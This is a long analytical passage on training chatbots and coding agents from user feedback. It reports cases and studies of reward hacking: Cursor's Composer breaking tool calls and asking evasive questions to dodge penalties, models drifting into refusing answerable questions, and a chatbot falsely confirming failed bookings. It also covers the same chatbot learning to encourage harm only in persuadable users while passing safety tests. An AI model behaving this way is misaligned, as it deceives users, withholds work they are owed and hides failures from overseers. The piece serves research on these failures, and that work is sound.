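These biases do different kinds of damage. The team trains its model on fixed conversation histories and changes only the final response. All the candidate responses share the same topic and earlier turns, so a bonus for romantic role-play or a cheerful user mostly cancels out in comparisons between them. The classifier has still learned patterns that don't help it choose. Delayed feedback and the ending bias are more dangerous because they raise the reward for particular kinds of response, which the model can learn to write.

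The reward model isn't the only source of unwanted behaviour, however. In one experiment, the team removed all emojis from the text that the reward model scored, so it could no longer favour them. The average number of emojis still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps. The team's explanation is that language models copy the style of earlier turns, which contained emojis. Because behaviour can change for reasons like this, it is useful that Han and colleagues' baseline went through the same training without the hearts reward. The comparison makes it much easier to attribute the extra goodbyes to that reward.

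### The failure of version 12

The character team went through 15 versions of its model in 2024 and 2025. From version 8 on, it tested each new version on real users for a week. It measured how regularly people engaged with the characters ("engagement breadth") and how much they engaged, counting only those who engaged at all ("depth").

Before each release, the team also calculated win rates, which show how often a reward model scores the new version's response above the previous version's. The team used one reward model trained on conversations with internal testers and another trained on conversations with real users.

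| Version | Win rate, user traffic | Win rate, internal traffic | Engagement breadth | Engagement depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 52.2% | 49.7% | −0.4% | +3.5% |
| 9 | 53.6% | 59.4% | +1.7% | +1.4% |
| 10 | 63.7% | 65.8% | +2.1% | +3.8% |
| 11 | 66.5% | 63.7% | +4.5% | +18.2% |
| 12 | 70.7% | 43.7% | +0.05% | −2.9% |
| 13 | 58.8% | 57.3% | +2.1% | +19.4% |
| 14 | 68.1% | 57.3% | +8.8% | +11.2% |
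| 15 | 55.7% | 50.3% | +0.4% | +5.0% |

Version 12 had the highest win rate of any version on user traffic, but on internal traffic it lost to its predecessor more often than it won. With real users, breadth stayed flat and depth fell by 2.9%, with a margin of error of 2.7 points either way, so the decline is only just statistically significant. The lack of any improvement matters more, given how well the version had done in earlier tests. The team concluded that training had pushed the model towards responses that the user-traffic reward model couldn't score reliably.

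The name "user traffic" refers to where the conversations came from. For its preference data, the team took pairs of responses from real users' conversations and had annotators choose the better one, so this probably wasn't a case of training on thumbs clicks. The team attributes the failure to overfitting to this reward model and doesn't mention thumbs-ups in its explanation. Predicted thumbs-ups may still have played some part, since the team gives version 12 as one reason for not training directly on user signals. The case is good evidence that a reward model can reward the wrong things after heavy training, but weak evidence about training on clicks.

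The team now wants win rates to stay below 65%, and ideally around 60%. It's a sensible idea to treat an unusually good score as a warning, and an operator could do the same with a sudden drop in thumbs-downs. But the team's own results don't support this particular limit very well. Versions 11 and 14 both exceeded it on user traffic and were among the most successful. The team says that versions 13 to 15 kept to the limit, although version 14 had a win rate of 68.1%. (A second reward model for user traffic, which compares two responses directly, gave it 64.0%.)

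The gap between the two win rates looks more useful, since it was 27 points for version 12 and at most about 11 for the others. Any threshold is still partly guesswork, because again there is only one clear failure to learn from.

### Choosing responses and training on them

The character team still uses predicted thumbs-ups, but only as one of several scores for picking the best candidate responses to train on. The model is less likely to learn to exploit the classifier this way than if the classifier's score were a direct reward, but the risk remains. Han and colleagues also trained on the best of several candidates, and their model still learned to say goodbye.

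More recent work supports the team's caution. Zhu, Cahn and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation*, studied Ash, a mental health chatbot made by Slingshot AI. They trained a model to predict how users would behave after each response, including whether they would complain, and combined 26 of these predictions into one score. Predicted complaints lowered the score. Most of their experiments used simulated users.

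Picking the best of eight responses by this score reduced complaints by 0.16 percentage points. One method of training on the same score raised them by 2.5 points, because the chatbot's responses collapsed into a repeated filler word. Online reinforcement learning raised complaints by 0.8 points and lengthened responses from 116 to 253 words without adding much content. Yet both trained models did much better than picking the best response on the researchers' main measure, the predicted chance that users would come back.

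Other training methods avoided these failures. The share of users who returned after a week was 2.6 percentage points higher with the model Slingshot AI eventually released than with the previous one. The training method can therefore matter as much as the signal, and penalizing a model for complaints doesn't guarantee fewer complaints.

### Engagement is a proxy too

Version 12 counts as a failure because people engaged less with it, but engagement is itself a proxy. People may send more messages because they enjoy the conversation, because the character keeps misunderstanding them, or because they are lonely and find it hard to stop. The character team reports engagement in detail but doesn't claim to measure whether users are better off.

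Meta also found that watch time and likes didn't capture what people wanted to see in their video feeds, according to PPC Land's *Meta shifts Facebook Reels beyond engagement metrics with new user survey model* (2026). It began asking randomly chosen users how well a video matched their interests and used the answers to improve its recommendations. Meta says in *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) that the surveys have helped, but that it still wants to reduce bias in whom they reach.

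Hearts and engagement can also conflict. An unnecessary goodbye may earn a heart even though it ends the conversation, while an unnecessary question may prolong the conversation without earning one. A developer who replaced hearts with engagement would probably get rid of the goodbyes, but the chatbot might then keep trying to stop people from leaving.

Whether users come back is in some ways a better measure because it reflects more than a single conversation, but flattery can raise it too. When Zhu and colleagues selected responses only by whether the simulated user was likely to agree with the chatbot, predicted return visits rose 95% as much as they did with the full 26-signal score. Signs of distress in users' messages also fell by 2.9 percentage points, but the messages had become shorter, and the researchers concluded that users were revealing less about themselves, not feeling better.

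## Avoiding tasks that might earn a bad rating

Meta's chatbot ended conversations early because goodbyes earned heart reactions. A system penalized for bad outcomes has an incentive to go further and avoid the task itself, because users can't reject an edit it never made. The number of bad outcomes then falls because there are fewer outcomes to judge.

The clearest published case is Composer, a model made by Cursor, which also makes the AI code editor of the same name. Composer reads a project's files, runs commands and edits code for the user. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes how Cursor trains the model on real users' interactions with it, and how the model twice learned to avoid difficult work. The training uses implicit feedback, such as whether users keep an edit, and the paper doesn't mention thumbs-down clicks.

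### A new version every five hours

In each training cycle, Cursor collects billions of tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) from users' sessions with the current version of Composer. It converts users' reactions into rewards and uses them to adjust the model. It then tests the new version and releases it if the results show no significant decline. The cycle takes about five hours, so Cursor can release several versions a day. Speed matters because rewards are most informative about the version of the model they came from. Jackson and colleagues warn that older data would make over-optimisation more likely.

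In an A/B test of Composer 1.5, users' projects retained the model's edits 2.28% more often, users sent dissatisfied follow-up messages 3.13% less often, and response times fell by 10.3%. Cursor doesn't give the underlying rates, the number of users or the margins of error. It also doesn't say whether the percentages are relative changes, though they probably are.

### Broken tool calls

Composer reads files and runs commands by writing tool calls, which are instructions that Cursor's software carries out. Cursor originally dropped an example from the training data if it contained an invalid call. Composer learned to write invalid calls on tasks where it was likely to fail, which let it avoid the negative reward.

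Training can lead a model to break calls without planning to, although Jackson and colleagues say that Composer did so "deliberately". Every model occasionally writes an invalid call. Training makes failed attempts less likely but neither rewards nor penalises broken calls, so on tasks where most attempts fail, broken calls make up a growing share of the model's output.

A simple calculation shows when this pays. Suppose a success earns +1, a failure earns −1, and a discarded case counts as 0. If an attempt succeeds with probability *p*, its average reward is

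*p* × 1 + (1 − *p*) × (−1) = 2*p* − 1

This is negative when *p* is below one half, so the model does better by escaping those tasks. *TIAR* (2026) derives the same threshold for models that can answer a question or decline it.

In this invented example, a model gets 600 easy tasks and 400 hard ones. It succeeds 90% of the time on the easy tasks and 30% of the time on the hard ones.

| Invented example | Attempts everything | Breaks its calls on hard tasks |
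|---|---|---|
| Successes | 660 | 540 |
| Counted failures | 340 | 60 |
| Discarded cases | 0 | 400 |
| Failure rate among counted cases | 34% | 10% |
| Total reward if broken calls are discarded | 320 | 480 |
| Total reward if broken calls count as failures | 320 | 80 |

By escaping, the model gains reward and appears far more reliable, while users lose 120 tasks that it would have done correctly.

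The threshold of one half depends on the training method. Many methods subtract an average reward, so that only above-average results count as good. If the developer subtracts the average over all counted tasks, a discarded task is worth as much as an average one. A model that succeeds on 80% of its attempts then gains by avoiding any task where its chance of success is below 80%.

Cursor fixed the problem by counting broken calls as negative examples. In the calculation, a broken call now earns −1, and an attempt earns an average of 2*p* − 1, where *p* is the chance of success. The model therefore scores higher by attempting any task it has some chance of completing than by avoiding it with a broken call.

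The fix works less well if the developer scores only the end result of a long task. Cursor's later *Introducing Composer 2.5* points out that one faulty call among hundreds has little effect on the final reward, so Cursor also trained that model on feedback about the specific step that went wrong.

Penalties alone would give a model a stronger incentive to avoid tasks than Cursor's loophole did. Suppose a developer subtracts reward for each thumbs-down and gives none for a success. Suppose also, using hypothetical rates, that users press thumbs-down on 5% of failures, 0.2% of successes and 0.5% of clarifying questions. An attempt with an 80% chance of success would then draw a thumbs-down 1.16% of the time, more than twice as often as a question. The model would lose less reward on average by asking whenever its chance of success is below about 94%.

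### Questions that put off risky edits

The second failure was harder to fix. Part of Composer's reward came from its edits, and the model learned to put off risky ones by asking clarifying questions, because it received no penalty for code it hadn't written. Cursor says "a particular quirk" in its reward function kept this incentive from reversing, but doesn't describe the quirk. Without a fix, the model would have made far fewer edits. Cursor noticed the trend through monitoring and changed the reward function to stabilise the editing rate.

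Cursor couldn't treat these questions like broken calls, because a good assistant sometimes has to ask. The value of a question depends on whether the answer helps:

| Invented example | Ambiguous request | Clear but difficult request |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of success if the model edits at once | 40% | 40% |
| Chance of success if it asks first | 90% | 40% |
| Reward for editing at once | −0.2 | −0.2 |
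| Reward for asking, if a question always earns 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Reward for asking, if a question counts as a failure | −1 | −1 |
| Reward for asking, if the later edit decides | 0.8 | −0.2 |

The model asks in both cases if questions always earn 0, and in neither if they count as failures. Only the last rule distinguishes the two cases, and a small penalty for taking the user's time would discourage the useless question. Cursor hasn't said whether its fix works this way. The rule also needs to score sessions where the user leaves without answering, because excluding them would reopen the loophole.

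Cursor's model asked too many questions because asking let it avoid a penalty. Meta's character team had the opposite problem, since its thumbs-up classifier undervalued clarifying questions. In both cases, the reward for asking didn't reflect how the task turned out.

*Abstain-R1* (2026) describes a reward meant to encourage only useful refusals. On an unanswerable question, the model earns 0.3 for declining and another 0.7 if it correctly explains what is missing. It loses reward for declining an answerable one. The method requires someone to label in advance which questions are answerable, and nobody does that for live requests to a coding assistant.

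### When a pause is justified

Developers trying to stop evasion can easily punish justified caution too. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian (2026), in *Designing for Doubt*, argue that common product metrics already penalize such caution. An agent that asks more questions tends to have a lower task success rate and need more turns per task, even if every question was necessary. They support this with reasoning, not data from real products.

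Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian also criticise benchmarks. In WebArena, which tests how well agents use websites, an agent that takes extra steps to check something may run out of steps and get no credit. They cite an audit showing that graders can also reward inaction. On another benchmark, τ-bench, an agent that returned only empty responses scored 38%, more than GPT-4o.

They describe three situations in which an agent should pause:

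- Required information is missing. If a user asks the agent to give Sarah a bonus and the company employs two Sarahs, the agent should ask which one.
- The agent can't confirm something it relies on, such as whether a server has restarted. It should run one limited check and hand over to a person if that doesn't settle the matter.
- The next step has serious consequences and the user hasn't approved it. The agent should state exactly what it will do and ask for permission.

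When a model has good reason to pause, it also says what is missing and offers a way to continue the task. Composer's broken calls did neither. Its questions are harder to judge from outside, because a question can sound sensible even when the request was already clear. A question is evasive if the model asks it because the risk of failure is high rather than because the request leaves something out.

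Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian measured both errors by testing seven models on 144 simulated tasks in personnel management and server administration. The agent should have stopped in 120 of them, and the user had clearly approved the action in the other 24. They compared a prompt that told the model to work efficiently and not delay, a prompt that asked for care, and a version with automatic checks on each tool call. For three of the models, the table shows the share of risky tasks the agent stopped, then the share of approved tasks it completed.

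| Model | Told to be efficient | Told to be careful | With automatic checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 53% / 79% | 83% / 4% | 90% / 92% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 51% / 92% | 63% / 83% | 88% / 75% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 62% / 29% | 76% / 8% | 90% / 79% |

A mild request to be careful made GPT-4o stop on nearly all the approved tasks. This would have looked like an improvement to someone who counted only harmful actions, but the reckless version would have scored better on completed tasks.

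The results are preliminary. With 24 approved tasks, each one changes the figure by about 4 points, and most of the tasks are paraphrases of a few originals. The version with automatic checks also included an instruction not to ask again once the user had agreed, which could explain part of its success on approved tasks. The experiment changed only prompts and software, so it doesn't show what models learn from penalties.

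Cursor also tests for both errors. According to its *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), one set of tests examines how the model handles ambiguous requests, and another checks whether it edits code when it should only answer a question.

Sometimes a developer wants the model to hold back. Cursor's Tab feature suggests code as the user types, and unwanted suggestions are distracting. Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, gives a simplified version of its reward: 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. The average reward for a suggestion is

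0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*) = *p* − 0.25

so the model should make a suggestion only if the user has more than a 25% chance of accepting it. The new model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted 28% more of those it made. If both figures are relative, the total number of accepted suggestions rose by only about 1% (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01). The main benefit was fewer interruptions. Silence costs little here because users can simply keep typing, whereas someone who has asked Composer to fix a bug still has the bug.

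### Other cases of learned avoidance

Experiments on mathematics show the same loophole as Composer's broken calls. In *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report*, He, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a model to solve problems within a limit of about 8,000 tokens. Software marked the answers, without user feedback. Answers that ran past the limit normally counted as wrong, though some might have been right with more space, so the researchers tried leaving such answers out of training.

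The share of unfinished answers then rose steadily. Accuracy among the finished ones improved, but accuracy over all problems fell, because

overall accuracy = share finished × accuracy among finished answers

If a model finishes 60% of its answers and gets half of those right, it solves 30% of the problems. If it finishes only 45% and gets 60% of those right, it solves 27%. He and colleagues say the result appears to be a form of reward hacking. When they later raised the limit to about 32,000 tokens, the model was no more accurate than one trained with the penalty.

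Other researchers have had better results from discarding unfinished answers. In *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* (2025), discarding them stabilised the earlier stages of training, although the final stage went better without it. *Breaking Training Bottlenecks* (2026) found that discarding all of them gave a quick improvement followed by a decline, and that discarding only those that met certain conditions worked better. Dropping data is safest when the model can't influence which cases go missing, as with a server fault. A model can influence the length of its answers and has even more control over whether its tool calls are valid.

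Models can also learn to refuse too much when "I don't know" is an allowed answer. If the penalty for a wrong answer is *λ* instead of 1, answering has a higher expected reward than refusing only when *p*, the probability of being correct, is above *λ*/(1 + *λ*). With *λ* = 3, for example, the model should answer only when it is more than 75% sure. Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, show that training can miss this threshold badly and the model can drift towards refusing everything.

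Suppose a model gets 40% of questions right and *λ* is 1. Answering everything earns −0.2 on average, and refusing everything earns 0. The best strategy is to answer only the questions it will probably get right, which would earn more than 0. But if training makes the model more likely to refuse in general, instead of teaching it to decide question by question, it also refuses questions it could answer. As it refuses more, its average reward rises from −0.2 towards 0, so the training curve looks like steady progress.

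Once a model refuses most tasks, it has trouble recovering. If *a* is the probability that it answers, the pull of the reward on that probability is proportional to *a*(1 − *a*). This factor is 0.25 when the model answers half the time and about 0.01 when it answers 1% of the time. The usual KL penalty for drifting from the original model contains the same factor, so it also weakens when it should be pulling the model back.

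The proof covers a simplified model of the decision to answer. In tests on real language models, Che and colleagues found that within ten training steps the models stopped answering questions they could still solve. One larger model later began to recover, but the researchers ran that experiment only once. The same process could explain why Composer's editing rate would have fallen so steeply, if a habit of asking spread from risky edits to safe ones, but Cursor's account doesn't establish whether it did.

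Rewarding refusal does not always lead a model to refuse everything. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) rewarded a model equally for answering correctly and for admitting uncertainty, so refusing every question would have earned full marks. With a moderate KL penalty, the trained model declined 55.2% of the questions in PopQA, a trivia test, and 27.5% of those in GPQA, a difficult science test. It would otherwise have got most of the declined questions wrong. The KL penalty seems to have prevented a collapse here, so the danger Che and colleagues describe depends on the setup.

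Removing the reward for caution creates the opposite problem. In *TruthRL* (2025), a model that lost as much reward for declining as for a wrong answer almost stopped declining. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) adjusts the reward for refusal during training to prevent both errors. The reward falls, and can turn negative, if the model refuses too often, and rises if it refuses too rarely. Cursor's original reward for editing had no such correction.

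### Do real users make cheating harder?

Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that training in production gives a model more ways to exploit the reward. But they argue that these exploits are harder to get away with there, because "real users trying to get things done are less forgiving", whereas a model that cheats in a simulation gets a higher score. They add that if the reward truly captures what users want, a higher reward means a better model by definition.

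This is partly convincing. A user will notice an unfixed bug that a faulty automatic grader would mark as fixed. Real use also removes a problem specific to simulations. In Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Federico Cassano, Cursor's research lead for Composer 2, says that models sometimes detect that an environment is simulated and try tricks there that they don't use in production.

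However, both of Composer's failures happened with real users. People who got a broken tool call may well have been annoyed, but Cursor had discarded those examples, so their annoyance couldn't affect the reward. Cursor caught the excessive questions through its own monitoring, and it doesn't say how it discovered the broken calls. Monitoring also works in simulations, where Cursor used it to catch Composer 2.5 recovering deleted code from leftover files instead of rewriting it as the task required.

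The argument about the definition is true but doesn't help much, because the hard part is finding a reward that captures what users want. GitHub learned this with its coding assistant, Copilot, which it originally optimised for the highest possible acceptance rate. In *The road to better completions*, the company says that focusing heavily on this number could favour many short, simple suggestions. Users who accept such suggestions aren't being fooled, and each suggestion may be fine, but together they save little work. Users' impatience is even less of a safeguard against failures they can't see, such as an edit that passes a quick look and breaks something weeks later.

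Cursor's reported gains are open to the same doubt, since a model can raise the share of edits that users keep and reduce complaints by avoiding difficult edits. In the example with 600 easy and 400 hard tasks, suppose users keep only successful edits. Skipping 40 of the hard tasks would raise the share of kept edits from 66% to 67.5%, a relative gain of about 2.3%, without improving any edit. There's no evidence that this produced Cursor's result, but the published figures can't rule it out because they omit how often each version made an edit.

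Cursor is also a vendor describing its own product. It deserves credit for publishing two embarrassing failures, which few companies do. But it gives no rates for either, so outsiders can't tell how many users the failures affected, how long they lasted or how well the fixes worked.

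## Hiding failures and targeting persuadable users

Composer avoided bad outcomes by not finishing difficult tasks. A system that tries a task and fails can also avoid a bad rating by reporting that it succeeded. This works if users rate the response before they find out what the system did, or if they never find out. Someone who asks a chatbot to book a hotel sees the chatbot's messages but not its exchange with the booking site. If the booking fails and the chatbot confirms it anyway, the user may not find out until they arrive at the hotel, long after the conversation where they could have pressed thumbs-down.

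A false report lowers *n*, the share of failures that users notice, as does any mistake that is hard to spot. But with a false report, the system's input contains evidence of the failure, such as an error message, that the user's screen doesn't show.

### When raters see only part of the work

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024) analyses mathematically what happens when a developer trains on the judgments of people who see only part of what a system did. Averaged over everything the system does,

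perceived quality = true quality + overestimation − underestimation

Overestimation is the credit that raters give for work the system did badly or not at all. Underestimation is the good work they miss.

Suppose training for perceived quality produces a policy that raters like better than the truly best one, although it is worse. Its perceived quality is higher and its true quality is lower, so overestimation minus underestimation must have grown. That can happen in two ways:

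- Overestimation rises, as when a chatbot confirms a booking that failed. The paper calls this "deceptive inflation".
- Underestimation falls, which means the policy has given up some real quality to make its work more visible. A coding agent might write a long account of its tests instead of fixing another bug. The paper calls this "overjustification".

The paper's theorem is that at least one of the two must occur whenever training for perceived quality produces a policy that isn't truly the best and the best policy doesn't get the highest perceived quality. Neither definition requires an intention to deceive.

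Suppose a booking site rejects 20 of 100 requests, and a slow retry would succeed for 5 of those. An honest agent retries, makes 85 bookings and reports 15 failures. A dishonest agent doesn't retry, makes 80 bookings and tells users that all 100 succeeded. Users who believe these reports will credit the honest agent with 85 bookings and the dishonest one with 100.

The theorem compares perfectly optimised policies, so developers can't use it to predict how soon such behaviour will appear in ordinary training or how bad it will get.

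### Four simulated services

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) tested this with simulated thumbs-ups and thumbs-downs. The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model that had already had safety training, and placed it in four kinds of conversation.

| Setting | What happens | Opening situations |
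|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | The user feels a strong urge to do something harmful, such as gambling or taking drugs, and likes responses that support it. | 76,800 |
| Booking | The user wants a flight, hotel, table or ticket, but the booking tool returns an error that the user can't see. | 12,800 |
| Advice on an action | The user is unsure whether to do something harmful. If they do it, they enjoy it and rate later responses more highly. | 25,600 |
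| Political questions | The user reveals a political opinion and likes agreement. | 12,800 |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the opening situations. Another language model, usually a second copy of Llama, played the user and scored each response from 1 to 10. The researchers then trained the chatbot in rounds:

1. The chatbot holds a batch of conversations, and the simulated users score them.
2. The researchers label the best-scoring sixteenth thumbs-up and the worst-scoring sixteenth thumbs-down, and discard the rest.
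3. They train the chatbot on these labels with KTO, which makes liked responses likelier and disliked ones less likely.
4. They repeat the process with the updated chatbot until the average score stops rising.

The labels stand in for real clicks because the simulated users were very bad at following instructions to give feedback only occasionally. As a result, one conversation in sixteen gets a thumbs-down in every round, however good or bad the chatbot is, so the experiment can't show a falling thumbs-down rate. The nearest equivalent is the average score, which training raised.

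Before training, the chatbot behaved well except for some bad advice in the third setting. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training and grew more extreme. In one conversation, a pharmacist with a gambling problem was thinking of selling medication from her workplace to buy lottery tickets. The trained chatbot called the theft "a temporary loan" and told her it was proud of her. In another, it encouraged a transplant patient to skip a dose of the medicine that prevents organ rejection.

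### Bookings that never happened

The booking setting is the most relevant to thumbs-down feedback because it doesn't depend on unusual users. Users can't see the failed tool call, so any of them could believe a false confirmation.

The simulated user tended to give the chatbot a low score when it mentioned the error, so training made the chatbot mention errors less often. Instead, it claimed that the booking had gone through, asked for more details as if nothing had happened, or cast doubt on whether the user should book at all, for instance by asking if they really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

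In one example, a user wants a table at a rooftop restaurant for an anniversary. The booking fails, and the error message includes an instruction not to give false information when this happens. The trained chatbot replies that it has "successfully booked a table" and wishes the couple a wonderful evening.

The formula for training with a KL penalty shows how such lies could spread from almost nothing. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10% of users press thumbs-down when a chatbot admits a failed booking and 0.5% do when it falsely confirms one. The reward is again the log-odds that a response avoids a thumbs-down. The odds are 9 to 1 for the honest message and 199 to 1 for the false one, about 22 times better. If the original model lies once in 1,000 failed bookings, training with *β* = 1 raises this to about 2%. With *β* = 0.25, the factor of 22 applies four times over, and the model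 lies in more than 99% of cases. (KTO follows a different formula, but it pushes in the same direction.)

A rating given after the trip would reverse the incentive, since few people thank a chatbot for a table that doesn't exist.

### Finding the few who can be persuaded

In these first experiments, every simulated user rewarded harmful responses. That is unrealistic for therapy conversations, where many people would rather hear a difficult truth than be encouraged to relapse. Williams and colleagues therefore divided the users into "gameable" users, who rewarded encouragement, and others, who rewarded responsible advice. The chatbot could read a short profile of each user, which described gameable users as gullible or overly dependent on it and the others as independent.

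Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the chatbot learned to encourage harmful behaviour in that group while responding appropriately to everyone else. The effect showed little sign of weakening as the group became smaller.

Feedback from 98% of users outweighs feedback from the other 2% only if the chatbot has to treat everyone alike. Suppose encouragement raises the score by 1 point with gameable users and lowers it by 1 point with the rest. If 2% of users are gameable, a chatbot that can't tell them apart loses an average of 0.96 points by encouraging everyone, so training suppresses the behavior. A chatbot that can tell them apart can encourage only the gameable users and gain 1 point in each of those conversations, whether they make up 2% of users or 50%. A smaller share provides fewer examples to learn from, but a service with a million conversations would still have 20,000.

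The researchers worried that the word "gullible" made the task too easy, so they tried other cues, with equal numbers of both kinds of user:

- **Favourite colour.** The profiles of gameable users mentioned something red, and the others something blue. The chatbot learned to target people who liked red, and it learned this faster than with the original profiles. Perhaps describing someone as gullible had made the model more careful at first.
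- **Subtle messages.** With no profile and only slight differences in what users wrote, the chatbot struggled to tell the groups apart after one message but had no trouble after two.
- **Identical openings.** Here the chatbot could learn about users only from how they replied. It gave harmful responses in 75% of conversations with gameable users and in 20% of those with the others.

The colour result is the most worrying because it means a system can use any detail that correlates with being easy to persuade to target users. A developer might think to remove information about users' psychological weaknesses, but wouldn't think to remove their favourite colour.

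Targeted harm is also nearly invisible in a thumbs-down rate. Suppose a chatbot receives 500 thumbs-downs across 100,000 conversations, 2,000 of which are with persuadable users. These users press thumbs-down on 1% of responsible answers, which gives 20 clicks, and on 0.2% of harmful ones. If the chatbot starts giving harmful answers in 75% of their conversations, their clicks fall from 20 to about 8. The total drops from 500 to 488, which looks like a small improvement and is well within chance variation, even though 1,500 conversations have encouraged users to harm themselves or others.

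### Why the remedies fell short

Mixing safety examples into every round of training did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when they made up 75% of the training data. Williams and colleagues took these examples from public datasets of safe and unsafe responses. General examples of good behaviour don't contradict what the model has learned about a particular kind of user, so the model can learn both.

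Filtering worked better and often reduced harm, but it wasn't reliable. The researchers had GPT-4o-mini read each conversation and remove harmful ones before training. They tried a simple instruction, a longer list of principles, and a scale from 1 to 5 on which anything above 2 counted as too harmful. In a fourth version, they used the harmful conversations as examples of what to avoid. No version was clearly the best, and combining their strengths didn't help.

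In the booking setting, the filter stopped the chatbot from learning to falsely claim that a booking had succeeded. But the chatbot learned to talk users out of booking instead, which is harder to recognise as deception. This happened even though the researchers let the filter read the tool's error messages and told it that users couldn't see them and that hiding an error was deceptive.

The filter failed for different reasons in different settings. In booking and advice, it missed much of the subtler manipulation. In therapy talk and political questions, it caught most of the harmful conversations, but the chatbot learned to produce them from the borderline cases that remained.

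This could happen if, for example, gameable users prefer a response with a harm score of 1.8 on the 5-point scale to one with a score of 1.2. Both pass the filter, so the chatbot learns that a little more encouragement is better. When it goes past 2, the filter discards the conversation, so the chatbot isn't penalized and doesn't learn to stop there. Composer's broken tool calls went unpenalized in the same way, but Cursor's solution of using such cases as negative examples wasn't enough here.

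### What the safety tests missed

Williams and colleagues also ran the trained chatbots through two public tests of sycophancy and one of toxic language. Even chatbots trained entirely on gameable users often scored about the same as before training. The chatbot that had learned to target 2% of users in therapy conversations scored no differently from the original model. Standard test questions don't include a profile of a gullible user, so they never trigger the behaviour.

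Adding safety data made the therapy chatbot's failures harder to detect. It improved the chatbot's test scores without making it much less harmful, so a developer who relied on the tests would have concluded that the safety data had worked.

Having a language model read conversations like those in training worked better, at least when the harm was blatant. But only the developer can do this, because an outside tester doesn't know which kinds of users appeared in training.

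The chatbot's written reasoning wasn't a reliable warning either. The researchers asked one trained chatbot to examine its motives before answering. It nearly always justified harmful advice as good for the user, although training had never rewarded its reasoning. They call this "RL-induced motivated reasoning" and caution that such text may not reflect how the model reaches its answer. In the booking setting, the chatbot stopped inventing booking details when asked to write out its reasoning, but it still didn't mention the error.

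### How far the simulation carries

No real people took part in these experiments. The researchers say collecting feedback from real users over many rounds would have been expensive and, in these settings, possibly unethical. They call the advice setting unrealistic because users who make a harmful choice have a good experience and then rate the chatbot more highly. The booking tool also fails every time, so the chatbot never has to distinguish successes from failures.

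The simulated users also scored every conversation, and the training used only the highest- and lowest-scoring ones. Real thumbs clicks are far rarer and noisier, which would probably slow the learning, but a large service has many more conversations than the experiment did.

The models are also old and small. The researchers got similar results with Google's Gemma 2 models, up to 27 billion parameters, but a more capable 2026 model might resist the pressure better or be much better at recognising whom it can persuade. The experiment shows that ordinary training on flawed feedback can produce targeted manipulation, but it can't show how often this happens in commercial products.

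### Wrong answers that human raters accept

Williams and colleagues cite a study with human raters as support for their simulation. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) asked whether training makes wrong answers more convincing to people. Their raters judged whether answers were correct and earned more when they judged correctly. The raters didn't press thumbs buttons or rate answers to their own questions.

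The study used two tasks. In one, a model read a long story, chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. In the other, a model wrote a program to solve a problem, and the researchers checked the program with an average of 34 automatic tests. The models, Llama-2-7B and DeepSeek-Coder-7B, were small even for their time.

For the story questions, the researchers trained one model on a reward based on people's judgments of such arguments and another on a general reward based on people's preferences between chatbots. For programming, they rewarded programs that passed the two easiest tests. This imitated their human raters, who typically wrote only two or three simple tests.

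Then 35 experienced readers had three minutes to judge each answer about a story, and 10 students with programming experience had ten minutes to judge each program. They didn't know whether an answer came from the model before or after training.

| | Stories, specific reward | Stories, general reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Increase in answers that raters accepted | 6.0 points | 9.4 points | 14.3 points |
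| Raters' error rate, before and after | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong answers accepted as right, before and after | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models barely became more accurate. *The Policy Cliff* (2025) gives a change in correctness of −1.8 for the general-reward result. With the specific reward, the raters did worse than chance.

These figures give a rough idea of how far a thumbs-down rate could fall. If we count a failure as noticed when a rater doesn't accept a wrong answer, the share noticed fell from 59% to 35% for stories with the specific reward, from 53% to 30% with the general reward, and from 70% to 52% for programs. If users gave a thumbs-down to a constant share of the failures they noticed, thumbs-downs on wrong answers would drop by 41%, 44% and 26%, respectively, without the model making fewer mistakes.

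The raters were still careful. They used the full three minutes on stories both times, and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs than on the original's (558 seconds compared with 540). But the trained model's arguments for wrong answers contradicted themselves less often and contained more convincing invented evidence. Its programs were also harder to read, so raters had to rely on their own tests, and the faulty programs often passed all of them. One such program passed only 26.8% of the official tests, while the original model's version passed 58.3% but failed the rater's first test.

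### A failed replication

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll have since examined the study's code and argue, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, that flaws in the training setup explain much of the result. Carroll also co-led the study with simulated users, so the criticism comes partly from someone who takes the general danger seriously.

They found that the software cut the stories off after a few hundred tokens, although the full stories averaged about 5,000. According to GPT-4o, 86% to 88% of the shortened stories lacked enough information to answer the question, so the model being trained could usually answer correctly only by luck. The reward model didn't see the story at all, so it could reward an argument only for sounding right. When Chandna and colleagues reran the original setup, the trained model gave the same letter, either A or B, about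 98% of the time.

They then repeated the training with the general reward, but gave both models the full story. They also switched to the newer Llama 3.1 and had the model reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original experiment it had stayed around 50%. When they kept the newer model but shortened the stories again, the model learned little, though its accuracy didn't fall as the reward rose. The full story therefore accounted for most of the gain in accuracy.

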